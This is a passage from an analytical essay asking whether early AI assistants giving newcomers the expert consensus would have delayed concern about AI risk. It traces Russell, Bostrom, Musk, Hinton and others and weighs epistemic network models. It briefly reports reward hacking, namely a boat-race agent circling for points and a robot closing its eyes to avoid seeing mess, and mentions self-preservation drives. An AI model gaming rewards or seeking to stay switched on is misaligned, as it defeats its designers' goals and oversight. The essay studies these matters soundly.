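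Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its selection probably also missed many people its advisers didn't know. The advisers were presumably more likely to know people with friends in the field, which would make personal contact look more important than it was. The survey also includes almost nobody who looked into these ideas and then lost interest, so its figures can't show how many people each route brought in and then lost. This matters less for premise 3, which is about the people who stayed.

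No one introduced more than two of the respondents to AI risk, so the introductions came from many different people. Those people also had to learn about it somewhere, and some may have done so from blogs.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 36% of each generation of recruits come through personal contact with the previous one, and that the rest come through online reading. (This exaggerates the role of reading.) Then suppose assistants cut the number who come through reading to a fifth, and that each recruit goes on to introduce as many people as before. If *r* is the size of a generation compared with its size in real history, the next one is:

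next *r* = (0.64 × 0.2) + (0.36 × *r*)

People who were already involved are unaffected, so *r* starts at 1. The first generation of newcomers is 49% of its real size, the second is 30%, and the third is 24%. The figure eventually settles at 20%, the same as if nobody had introduced a friend, so personal contact only delays the loss in this model.

The result depends on the assumed cut to a fifth. If the people who would have joined were as stubborn as Tallinn, who wrote his own software to get through Yudkowsky's essays, perhaps 80% of them would have found the reading anyway, and each generation would settle at 80% of its real size. The result also depends on having no other source of recruits. A popular book, a worried professor or an alarming new AI system would bring in people who had neither read a blog nor met anyone who had.

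## Later steps that ran through books, colleagues and working AI systems

The calculation about recruits left out popular books, worried professors and alarming AI systems, all of which appeared from 2013 on. If they would also have appeared at about the same time in the replay, the fourth premise is false, because people who never found the blogs would have heard about AI risk elsewhere. But a professor may have got the argument from someone who read it on a blog, and in the replay that professor might never have become concerned. So for each later step, it matters where the people involved got the idea and who funded their work on it.

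### Stuart Russell

Russell is the best candidate for someone who would have become worried without the online writing. In *Human Compatible*, he traces his question to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question takes the panelists aback because they have been more interested in winning. It occurred to Russell that he could ask the leaders of AI something similar: "What if you succeed?" That became the title of the last section of his 1995 textbook. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he also ran a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most of the field wasn't interested in AI's long-term effects.

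He also knew the older warnings. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalls that Norbert Wiener wrote his 1960 paper after seeing a program learn to play checkers better than its programmer. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell complains that people read I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion, agree that it sounds right, and go back to work. An AI assistant in 2010 could have told people about these warnings, but they could already have found them in a good library.

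But they hadn't made Russell treat the problem as urgent. He says that in 1994 he didn't understand well why exactly people would fail to control AI. By 2013 he thought the issue was possibly the most important one facing humanity. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he says that "the community" had gradually refined its arguments over the previous few years. He was most convinced by the argument that a machine that is extremely good at pursuing a goal is dangerous if the goal is slightly wrong, which he illustrates with Bostrom's paperclip example.

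So the minority did supply part of his reasoning, but seemingly through academic publications, some of which he had read before the replay begins. His textbook's 2009 edition already discusses Yudkowsky's chapter and Omohundro's paper. In the passage that MIRI reprinted, he and Norvig add their own worry that an AI able to revise its values might read that people think it moral to kill insects because insect brains are so primitive, and then reason the same way about people.

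Russell was also reacting to progress in AI. He told GiveWell that the case for putting off the subject was weaker than it had been five or ten years earlier, because many parts of the field had sped up. The verdict on his concern is "independent" because I. J. Good, Wiener, a novel and progress in his own field would all have been there in the replay. His textbook shows that he had the main papers too.

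He took the subject to his colleagues in August 2013, when he chaired a panel in Beijing at IJCAI, a major AI conference. Bryson (2013), who was on the platform, describes it in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. It took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talks, and several speakers wondered whether everyone would have gone sightseeing, but the hall was completely full. The speakers included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute and Sebastian Thrun, a member of the 2009 AAAI panel, who was "extremely optimistic". When someone objected that past disasters had wiped out only particular groups, Bryson answered that groups are getting bigger.

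That audience is some evidence against premise 4. Hundreds of AI researchers were curious enough about the question to spend an afternoon in Beijing on it. They came because a famous colleague was asking it at their own conference, and an assistant's answer to newcomers would not have kept them away.

### The article of April 2014

In November 2013 Russell gave a talk to a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and told them that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". Five months later he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, put their names to a newspaper article on the same theme. Hawking's involvement made the article news around the world.

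The occasion was a Hollywood film, *Transcendence*, about a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine. American public radio had already phoned Russell that month to ask what he thought of it, though he hadn't seen it. In the replay, the film would still have come out and journalists would still have wanted an expert to quote.

The authors came to the subject in different ways. Hawking had been saying since at least 2001, years before LessWrong existed, that computers might develop intelligence and take over. Tegmark had spoken at the Singularity Institute's annual conference in 2011, so he had already met the minority in person. How Wilczek came to the subject is harder to trace.

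Three of the four, Hawking, Tegmark and Russell, were on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* also introduces them as its advisors. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the centre and paid to start it. At the end of the article, Hawking, Russell and colleagues named four organisations: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the new Future of Life Institute. Tallinn helped to found two of these and gave money to the other two.

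The verdict therefore depends on when people get their assistants. If they get them in 2010, Tallinn has already read Yudkowsky, the centre opens in 2012, and the article probably appears on time. If Tallinn has an assistant in 2007 and never finds that first essay, the board that the three sat on may never exist. Hawking would still have given interviews. In December 2014 an interviewer asked him about the new software he used to speak, and he replied that full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race. He didn't need co-authors or a research centre for newspapers to report this. The article therefore seems to have hastened the spread of concern by months rather than years.

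### Bostrom's book

An assistant would readily have treated *Superintelligence* as credible, because Oxford University Press published it in 2014, Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it, and academic journals reviewed it. Brundage (2015) calls it by far the best work on the subject to date in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Earlier writing had mostly appeared in conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists.

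The book also made the argument easier to criticise. Bostrom treats the speed of an intelligence explosion as the effort going into improving a system divided by how hard it is to improve. If the system gets good enough to do most of the work on itself, that effort grows as the system improves, and progress could become very fast unless further improvement also gets harder. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, replied that there is surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between how much people spend on improving a technology and how fast it improves. Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, arguing that intelligence is many separate skills and there is no single place to improve it.

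Hanson had made much the same objection to Yudkowsky in 2008, on Overcoming Bias. Quite a lot of Bostrom's book came out of the online discussion. Brundage mentions one borrowing, Yudkowsky's point that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably small compared with that between Einstein and a superintelligence. Bostrom also builds on Omohundro's 2008 paper.

A filter on what newcomers read wouldn't have prevented Bostrom's book, because the people involved weren't newcomers. Bostrom had been publishing on superintelligence since the 1990s. By 2010 he had known Yudkowsky and Hanson for years, and his institute had been running since 2005, when it started with money the author James Martin gave Oxford. In the replay they all keep their blogs, email and offices. Bostrom might have lost some useful comments from people who joined the discussion later, and perhaps some donations.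 That could have made the book thinner or delayed it by a year or so, but it's hard to see how it would have stopped him, so the verdict is "independent".

(This wouldn't hold if the device had arrived in the mid-1990s. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky all took part in a transhumanist mailing list then, and a world in which people had asked a machine instead of joining mailing lists could have been very different.)

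The book also matters for premise 1. From 2014, assistants would have had a prominent academic book on one side of the dispute and some critical reviews on the other. Even an assistant that deferred to respectable sources could not easily have left Bostrom out. If assistants ever left the minority case out of their answers to newcomers, they could probably have done so for only about four years.

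AI assistants might still have described Bostrom's argument badly. Brundage complains about newspaper columns that claimed to refute Bostrom and Musk by listing things that AI couldn't do yet. Bostrom argued that making more capable systems safe could be hard enough to justify starting decades early, so the limits of AI in 2014 don't refute him. An assistant that averaged the press coverage could easily have repeated the columnists' mistake.

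### Musk, Puerto Rico and "Concrete Problems"

Musk came to the subject through a conversation with Demis Hassabis in 2012. Musk told him that colonising Mars would be a backup for humanity if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligent AI could follow people there, which Musk had apparently not considered. Musk invested in DeepMind, partly to keep an eye on it. In August 2014 he told his Twitter followers to read Bostrom's book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

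DeepMind's start and Bostrom's book did not depend on what newcomers could read after 2010, so Musk's concern did not either. He also had many friends in the small circle of investors around Peter Thiel, and could have heard the argument from several of them.

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people who worried about superintelligence at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The conference's open letter was deliberately mild. Its signatories recommended research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and didn't mention extinction. Russell drafted the letter and signed it first. Musk was the 37th signatory, and thousands followed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Musk also gave $10 million for research. Quanta Magazine reported that about 300 research groups had applied for a share by the end of March, and Brundage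 reports that $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

Without an institute to organise it, something smaller would probably have happened. In February 2014 Russell told GiveWell that the field mainly lacked a technical framework, and that the best way to get one might be a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers. He suggested GiveWell talk to Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, the co-chairs of the AAAI panel, as well as Bostrom, among others. A dozen academics on a retreat wouldn't have impressed the public as much as Musk's money did, but they could have written much the same letter. The verdict is "hastened", by perhaps a year or two.

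OpenAI's founding later that year is harder to judge. Musk and Altman started it partly because they feared what Google might do with DeepMind. Musk's worry didn't depend on the blogs, though Altman's may have. In the 2023 post where he credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind, Altman also said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman could have been exaggerating to tease Yudkowsky, who thinks building such companies was a terrible idea. The post also doesn't show when or how Altman came across Yudkowsky's work, so it is a guess that the blogs hastened OpenAI's founding.

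In June 2016 six researchers, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper avoided superintelligence almost entirely. Its examples included a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it is rewarded only for cleaning, and one that closes its eyes so it can't see any mess. Such problems could come up in any lab, and machine learning researchers could work on them without having an opinion on whether AI could end the world.

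But several of the six had encountered the minority case years before. Dario Amodei had been on the 2011 call with Tallinn and Holden Karnofsky. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, was one of the two people who interviewed Russell for GiveWell. Paul Christiano had written about AI risk online and worked with people from MIRI. In the replay, some of them might have been working on something else in 2016.

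But working systems were starting to misbehave in the ways the six described. In the same year, an OpenAI program meant to win a boat race learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, because that earned more points than finishing. Somebody would have written about failures like this before long, but they might have treated them as an engineering nuisance and not asked what would happen if the program were much cleverer than its designers. The field could have taken a few more years to ask that question, so the verdict is "hastened".

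### Why AI researchers began to listen

Selman is an unusually good witness to how opinion changed, because he had co-chaired the study that recorded the consensus dismissal. He looks back at it in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website. He recalls that the general feeling in 2009 was that the subject deserved careful study but there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings came from outside AI, and the researchers thought them alarmist. About five years later, when he made the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently.

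Selman gives several reasons, mainly that machines had begun to see and hear. For over fifty years, researchers had built programs for reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that some other system would supply information about the program's surroundings, but none could. Even Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, drove "blind", in his word. Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to those older techniques, and he expected the combination to change the field. He adds that hardly anyone had predicted this. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the 1980s, and many researchers had given up on them before faster computers and more data made them work. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also spending money on a scale unprecedented in the field.

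He doesn't list essays, blogs or Bostrom's book among the reasons. The slides are brief notes, and "series of events" could cover a lot. But a co-chair of the sceptical panel mostly credits the technology, which suggests that many AI researchers would have become more receptive at about the same time in the replay.

They would have had a less clear idea of what to be receptive to. Selman writes that even the researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching had no consensus on what to do about it. He thinks the most promising direction is to build safeguards into AI systems, which he labels "Friendly AI by design (Russell)". "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, but Selman, a former AAAI panel chair, put the name of Russell, a Berkeley professor, beside it on his slide, which can only have helped the idea.

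Whether people took AI risk seriously depended a great deal on who raised it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a shifting set of objections in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone "besides random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people said that real AI experts still didn't believe in it. So he listed ten living AI researchers who had said that superintelligence might come fairly soon or could be extremely dangerous.

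Some of these ten would have been alternative routes for concern to spread in the replay. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, had taken superhuman AI seriously since 2006, after reading Ray Kurzweil and watching the progress in his field. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". David McAllester, who chaired the AAAI group on control, called the prospect of machines that keep improving themselves incredibly dangerous, and thought it prudent to consider friendly AI.

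The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alexander included people who merely expected superintelligence. Hans Moravec, for example, expected robots to replace humanity and looked forward to it. The list also included Shane Legg and Steve Omohundro, who already had ties to the Singularity Institute's circle. But Russell reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. If that was true, some researchers in 2015 were already concerned and needed only permission from someone respectable to say so.

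In his endorsement of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl says that the book made him a convert to Russell's concerns, and adds, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." Pearl had presumably heard of the outsiders, but even with no AI assistant to steer him away from their writing, he seems not to have listened until Russell made the case.

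Most machine learning researchers were slower to worry about AI risk, and the people who built the most impressive systems were, with a few exceptions, the last. Many regarded Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI, and Andrew Ng compared fears of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Safety work became respectable after 2016, but the usual response was polite indifference.

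### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, both changed their minds about AI risk in 2023. Both already had access to the argument. At a meeting in London in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and feared that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

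When he left Google in May 2023, Hinton said that he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but "Obviously, I no longer think that." He had always assumed that making computer models more like brains would improve them. The latest language models made him suspect that they already had a better way of learning, because thousands of copies can each study something different and then share what they have learned almost instantly, which people can't do.

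Bengio's views changed in stages. Brundage quotes him in early 2015 suggesting AI research might hit "a kind of wall" of complexity, so that computers might become as smart as people with quicker access to knowledge, but not superintelligent. Later he accepted that a few people should probably study the danger. In 2019 he endorsed *Human Compatible* as essential reading on machines that "do what we ask but not what we really intend", but he didn't reorganise his own work around the problem. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. They had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could be a few years or decades away.

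The verdict for both men is "independent". They had heard the argument in person or read it in a book by a colleague, but it became urgent to them only because of working AI systems. Reading about AI risk online in 2010 seems to have played no part.

The systems alone don't explain why some people became worried, though. LeCun looked at the same models and wasn't worried. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about the future of AI depend more on people's assumptions about history and technology than on technical knowledge. They cite Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and said that he was "mildly depressed".

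### Would capable AI have been enough?

The case against premise 4 is fairly strong. Russell, Hawking, Musk, Hinton and Bengio did more than anyone to make the subject respectable, and none seems to have needed a search engine to find it. Even if every newcomer in 2010 had believed the assistant and lost interest, ChatGPT would still have frightened some of the world's most famous computer scientists, and reporters would have reported what they said.

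The usual reply is that in 2023 these scientists joined an existing effort. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote the one-sentence statement about extinction and collected the signatures. Fisher and Severini note that the UN secretary-general responded in less than two weeks with proposals for governing AI worldwide. Without people whose job was to write such statements, Hinton's resignation might have been covered only briefly, as a sad story about a scientist who regretted his life's work.

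This reply is stronger for some parts of the preparation than for others. The vocabulary would have been easy to replace. In 1960 Wiener had already described the problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose, and a few worried professors could have coined new terms quickly. Organisations take longer to set up, but in 2023 governments and rich donors created new ones within months.

Trained people are much harder to replace, because experience takes years to build however much money is available. Someone who starts a doctorate on AI safety because of ChatGPT won't finish it for several years. By 2023 a few hundred people had already been working on AI safety for some time. Some ran safety teams inside the leading companies, and many had entered the field through the early community or through someone who had.

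Russell compares AI with nuclear physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, and by 1939 experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to make one possible. Russell calls five or six years an incredibly short time, and thinks that if superintelligent AI were that close, people wouldn't have a way to control it. Researchers starting from nothing in 2023 would have had to hope that he was wrong or that AI progress would slow down.

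But the replay might also have slowed AI down. ChatGPT came from a company founded by people worried about AI risk, and it relied on a training method that researchers with the same worry had helped develop. Google had invented the underlying network design and would probably have built similar models, but it was in less of a hurry to release them. If less concern in 2010 meant less competition in 2015, the system that alarmed Hinton might have come out later too. Concern would then have spread later, but not necessarily later relative to the technology, which is the dangerous kind of delay.

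It's impossible to put reliable numbers on these effects. If people had gotten AI assistants in 2010, the public alarm of 2023 would probably have come at about the same time, or a year or two later. The research field would have been smaller and less experienced, perhaps by a few years' work. If assistants had arrived early enough to keep Tallinn from reading Yudkowsky's essays, the field might have been most of a decade behind, because it would have lacked the money and introductions that built several of its institutions. Premise 4 is probably false about whether people would have become worried, but it may be partly true about whether anyone would have been ready to help them.

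## Whether the consensus answer would have been a mistake in 2010

An answer can be reasonable and still turn out to be false, so assistants would not necessarily have been wrong to give newcomers the consensus answer, even if it had left the field of AI safety smaller and less experienced. A doctor who examines a patient and says that a headache is probably nothing has given good advice, even if this patient is the rare one with a tumour. The same advice would have been bad if the doctor had skipped the examination, whether or not the headache went away.

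### Has the dismissal turned out to be false?

The consensus dismissal combined a forecast that the extreme outcomes were unlikely with a judgement that they weren't worth urgent attention. The forecast is hard to refute. No AI has caused the kind of catastrophe the minority feared, and even if one did, that wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. People still disagree about the danger. In July 2026 Semafor reported that the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted the US and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Critics dismissed the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity, which is a stronger claim than most of the minority made in 2010.

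The judgement about attention looks worse. If making superintelligence safe takes decades, people need to start long before it is close, and AI has advanced much faster than most researchers expected in 2009. But Selman, the panel's co-chair, later said that hardly anyone had predicted the breakthroughs in perception, so an assistant working from the record of 2010 could hardly have foreseen them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that even in March 2025, 76% of 475 researchers in an AAAI survey thought that scaling up current approaches, the method that now dominates the field, was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

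### The case for deferring to the experts

Robin Hanson, whose blog gave Yudkowsky his first large audience, wrote in *Contrarian Excuses* that "on average, contrarian views are less accurate than standard views." He thought honest contrarians should admit this, and that neutral outsiders should give most contrarian views a lower probability than the standard ones. In his view, a contrarian who wants more credence than that should point to some outward sign that tends to go with being right, and it isn't enough to say that people laughed at Galileo too.

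AI risk is a misleading example to test this on, because we picked it knowing that it later won the support of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several AI companies. Any rule that favours experts looks foolish if the only test case is one where many of the experts came round. Someone asking in 2010 or soon after could have picked plenty of other ideas:

- **Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider.** A few critics thought that the new particle accelerator near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Two of them sued in an American court in 2008 to stop it. High-energy collisions began in March 2010, and the Earth is still here.
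- **Collapse after peak oil.** Bloggers with a lot of charts argued that world oil production was about to decline for good, and some expected industrial society to go with it. Production instead rose for most of the next decade, largely because of American shale.
- **The E-Cat.** In January 2011 the Italian inventor Andrea Rossi demonstrated a tabletop device that supposedly produced energy by a form of cold fusion. Nobody has independently confirmed that it works.

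Peak oil writers are the most uncomfortable comparison for LessWrong. They were also intelligent amateurs who wrote long, quantitative posts about a neglected catastrophe, and some of their readers rearranged their lives because of what they read.

A newcomer would have had trouble telling these cases apart by reading more. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how outsiders usually end up not knowing what to think when a very smart person defends an unusual view at length and other people criticise it. One of its examples is Hanson's claim that healthcare doesn't improve health, which the essay's author took seriously until someone else wrote a detailed rebuttal. In 2010, hardly anyone with relevant expertise had written a detailed rebuttal of the case for worrying about AI, so a newcomer might have given that case more credence than it deserved.

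It also wouldn't have helped much to learn that most people who studied AI risk closely were worried about it, because someone who thought the idea was silly had little reason to spend years on it. People who study UFOs are self-selected in the same way.

The AAAI panel had good judgement about some other things. Horvitz and Selman report that its members discussed malware that might learn about people over long periods and then secretly act against them. They also asked what would follow if machines appeared to care about people without having any feelings. Both concerns look sensible now, so a newcomer would have had some reason to trust the panel about the future of AI.

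### The case against

Physicists answered the fear about black holes with an argument anyone could follow. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider could produce, and all of them had survived. Deferring to the physicists meant relying on an argument that other physicists could check.

The AAAI panel had published a conclusion with almost no argument. Its report was supposed to be provisional, but Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in an academic book three years later, still as the *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. The report doesn't make clear which worry the panel had rejected. It names Kurzweil as the source of the utopian view, but traces the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films. It says that members had reviewed writing on the intelligence explosion, but doesn't mention the argument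 that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. They may have found a flaw in that argument, but a reader can't tell whether they considered it.

The panelists also may not have been experts on the question. They knew how to build AI systems but had no special record of forecasting them. Some present-day evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, on how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and ordinary machine learning.

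| Idea | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
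| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing how uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is Omohundro's argument from 2008 under a later name. If most AI experts in this sample barely knew it after ChatGPT came out, its critics in 2010 had probably not given it much thought.

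The last two rows make the result less striking. Many AI experts don't know standard ideas in machine learning either, because they specialise. People can also know an argument without knowing its name, and 51% of the sample agreed that advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. About one in ten recipients replied to Field's emails, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

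Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The data support this only weakly. Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worried people may also have learned the vocabulary because they were worried.

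Field also had each participant read one of four texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. The sample was small and the passages were short, but if ignorance were the main problem, Russell's explanation would probably have had more effect.

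Even if few experts had endorsed the minority case, that was weaker evidence against it than it seemed. In *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, Hanson points out that people who want credit for an idea do better to reject it while it is unpopular and adopt it once it succeeds. An AI researcher in 2010 therefore had little to gain from endorsing the minority case early.

None of this made the Singularity Institute a better authority than AAAI. Its staff had no record of accurate long-range forecasts either, and most of them knew less about building AI. The lack of real experts was a reason to be less sure of any answer, including the Institute's.

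### What it costs to mention a long shot

An assistant doesn't have to believe a claim to tell people about it. Suppose that 5 in 100 claims like the minority's are right. If the assistant never presents the arguments for such claims, it will miss five true warnings. If it always presents them, it will draw attention to 95 false ones. Write *M* for the cost of missing a true warning and *A* for the cost of attention to a false one. Presenting the arguments pays when

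0.05 × *M* > 0.95 × *A*

or, dividing 0.95 by 0.05, when missing a true warning costs more than 19 times as much as attention to a false one. If each false claim wastes three hours of a newcomer's time, the 95 waste 285 hours in total. The five true warnings must then be worth more than 57 hours each.

The threshold rises to 99 times if 1 in 100 claims is right, and falls to 4 times if 1 in 5 is.

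Nobody knows the real share, and it would depend on which claims were counted. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined alleged false alarms about health and the environment for the European Environment Agency. Of 88 cases, only four were clearly false alarms, according to PreventionWeb. A critical article on Cambridge Network's website objects that the study counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and scientists were highly confident that the risk was low. This excluded baseless scares that never led to regulation, so the low count may make warnings look more reliable than they are. Most of the cases also weren't fringe claims, and a list that included the E-Cat and every predicted date for the end of the world would give a very different figure.

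The calculation leaves out several things, so it may not settle the matter, even though 57 hours is very little for a warning about human extinction.

The harm from missing a warning is only the part of the disaster that attention would have prevented, and one more newcomer reading about superintelligence usually doesn't prevent any of it.

The same calculation would also justify taking up almost any claim about a terrible enough outcome. A black hole at the collider would have killed everyone too, so even a tiny chance of one would have been enough. An assistant that followed this rule would have presented every prediction of catastrophe at length, and its users would soon have stopped reading them. People have limited attention, so each extra warning makes them less likely to notice the others.

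Attention to a true warning can also make things worse. People who worried about superintelligence helped DeepMind find its first big investor and helped start OpenAI. If the danger is real and those companies brought it closer, some of the attention did harm.

On the other hand, the assistant could have presented the minority case very briefly. The two-sided sample answer used about 35 words for it, which take perhaps ten seconds to read. Nineteen times ten seconds is a little over three minutes. A true warning about human extinction is surely worth three minutes of reading, even though one reader can do very little about it. Newcomers who then spent a month on Yudkowsky's posts would have chosen to do so.

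An assistant in 2010 could reasonably have reported that most leading researchers who had commented were sceptical, and a newcomer could reasonably have believed them. But stopping there would have been a mistake even on the evidence of the time, because the panel hadn't explained its view and had itself asked for more research. This judgement doesn't depend on hindsight, since the same policy of giving the arguments as well as the consensus works for the other ideas. If asked about the collider, the assistant could have described the critics' worry and the physicists' reply, and most people would have lost interest for a good reason.

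### How good advice for each reader can harm a community

The sum treats each newcomer separately. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) argues that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and vice versa. If that's right, an assistant could give every newcomer sensible advice and still leave the community worse at finding the truth.

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), shows how this could happen with four medical researchers comparing a familiar treatment with a new one that is in fact better. They initially put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that looks better to them, so only the last two test the new one. Both get unlucky results, each of which had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

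If all four share their results, each multiplies their odds by 0.4/0.6 twice. The most optimistic researcher drops from 66% to 46%, and the others end up lower still. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again, and further work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher hadn't heard about the colleague's result, they would have dropped only to about 56% and run another test. The group lost the better treatment because they shared everything, even though everyone reasoned correctly. The chance of two unlucky results is 16%.

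Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in which each researcher heard only from two neighbours found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, though they took much longer. Unlucky results stayed local, so some researchers kept working on the unpopular option, but good results also spread slowly.

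An assistant that everyone consults resembles the "royal family" in a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which Zollman built on. In that model, an endless line of people who learn only from their neighbours is sure to reach the truth, under mild assumptions. If everyone can also see the royal family, the line can settle on the wrong answer, because the family's bad luck misleads everyone at once. In the replay, a single panel's opinion could have had a similar effect through the assistant.

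*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model under many more conditions and found that the benefit of less communication usually disappears. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each run 1,000 trials a round, the benefit falls below two percentage points when the new treatment's rate is 51%, and the simulations show none at 52.5% or above. Larger groups do well with either level of communication. With Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers who all share their results find the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. If they hear only from their neighbours, they find it every time but take 1,977 rounds.

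The effect therefore appears only when there are few researchers, little data and two theories that are hard to tell apart. Work on machine superintelligence in 2010 fits that description fairly well. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these models describe. The match here is poor in at least one way, because Zollman's optimists keep running experiments that can prove them right, while people who believed the minority case in 2010 could write more essays but had no superintelligent machine to test. At best, their belief kept the arguments and a few trained people available until there were more capable systems to study. The replay also lets the existing minority keep working, so assistants would have shrunk the group that held the hypothesis without eliminating it.

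The evidence for the best-known historical example of Zollman's effect has weakened too. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. According to the usual story, this persuaded doctors to drop the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. They think other real examples of harm from too much communication may be hard to find.

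A more modest lesson has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues note that in all the models they discuss, a community does better if its members disagree for a while before they settle on an answer. Limiting communication can prolong disagreement, and so can stubborn people who keep investigating an unpromising theory. The early LessWrong had many such people.

### When everyone asks the same adviser

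Assistants also learn from the people they advise, which Zollman's models leave out. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of users, each trying to estimate a quantity. Each user combines their own measurements with the estimate of an AI adviser, which pools the users' beliefs. The users treat the adviser as an independent source, so they count their own opinions twice and become more confident. The adviser then learns from their increased confidence and passes it back to them.

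Whether this matters depends on how much the users and the adviser trust each other. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if the number of users, multiplied by the adviser's trust in them and by their trust in the adviser, is more than 1. With 100 users, both levels of trust only need to be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, but the shared confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs them.

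Something similar could have happened in the replay, because the assistant is updated with what people write. Reassured newcomers might have written in 2011 that experts saw little to fear. By 2013 the assistant would have had hundreds of such posts to learn from, all based on one panel's report.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In one of Qiu and colleagues' simulations, 100 AI-simulated people started out in two camps and consulted an "authority" that knew only what they had told it. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them held the same view. In records of real conversations with ChatGPT's underlying models, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, though in some cases it rose over time. Qiu and colleagues also point to influences that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking. For AI risk, the continued, visible improvement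 of AI systems was an especially strong influence of this kind.

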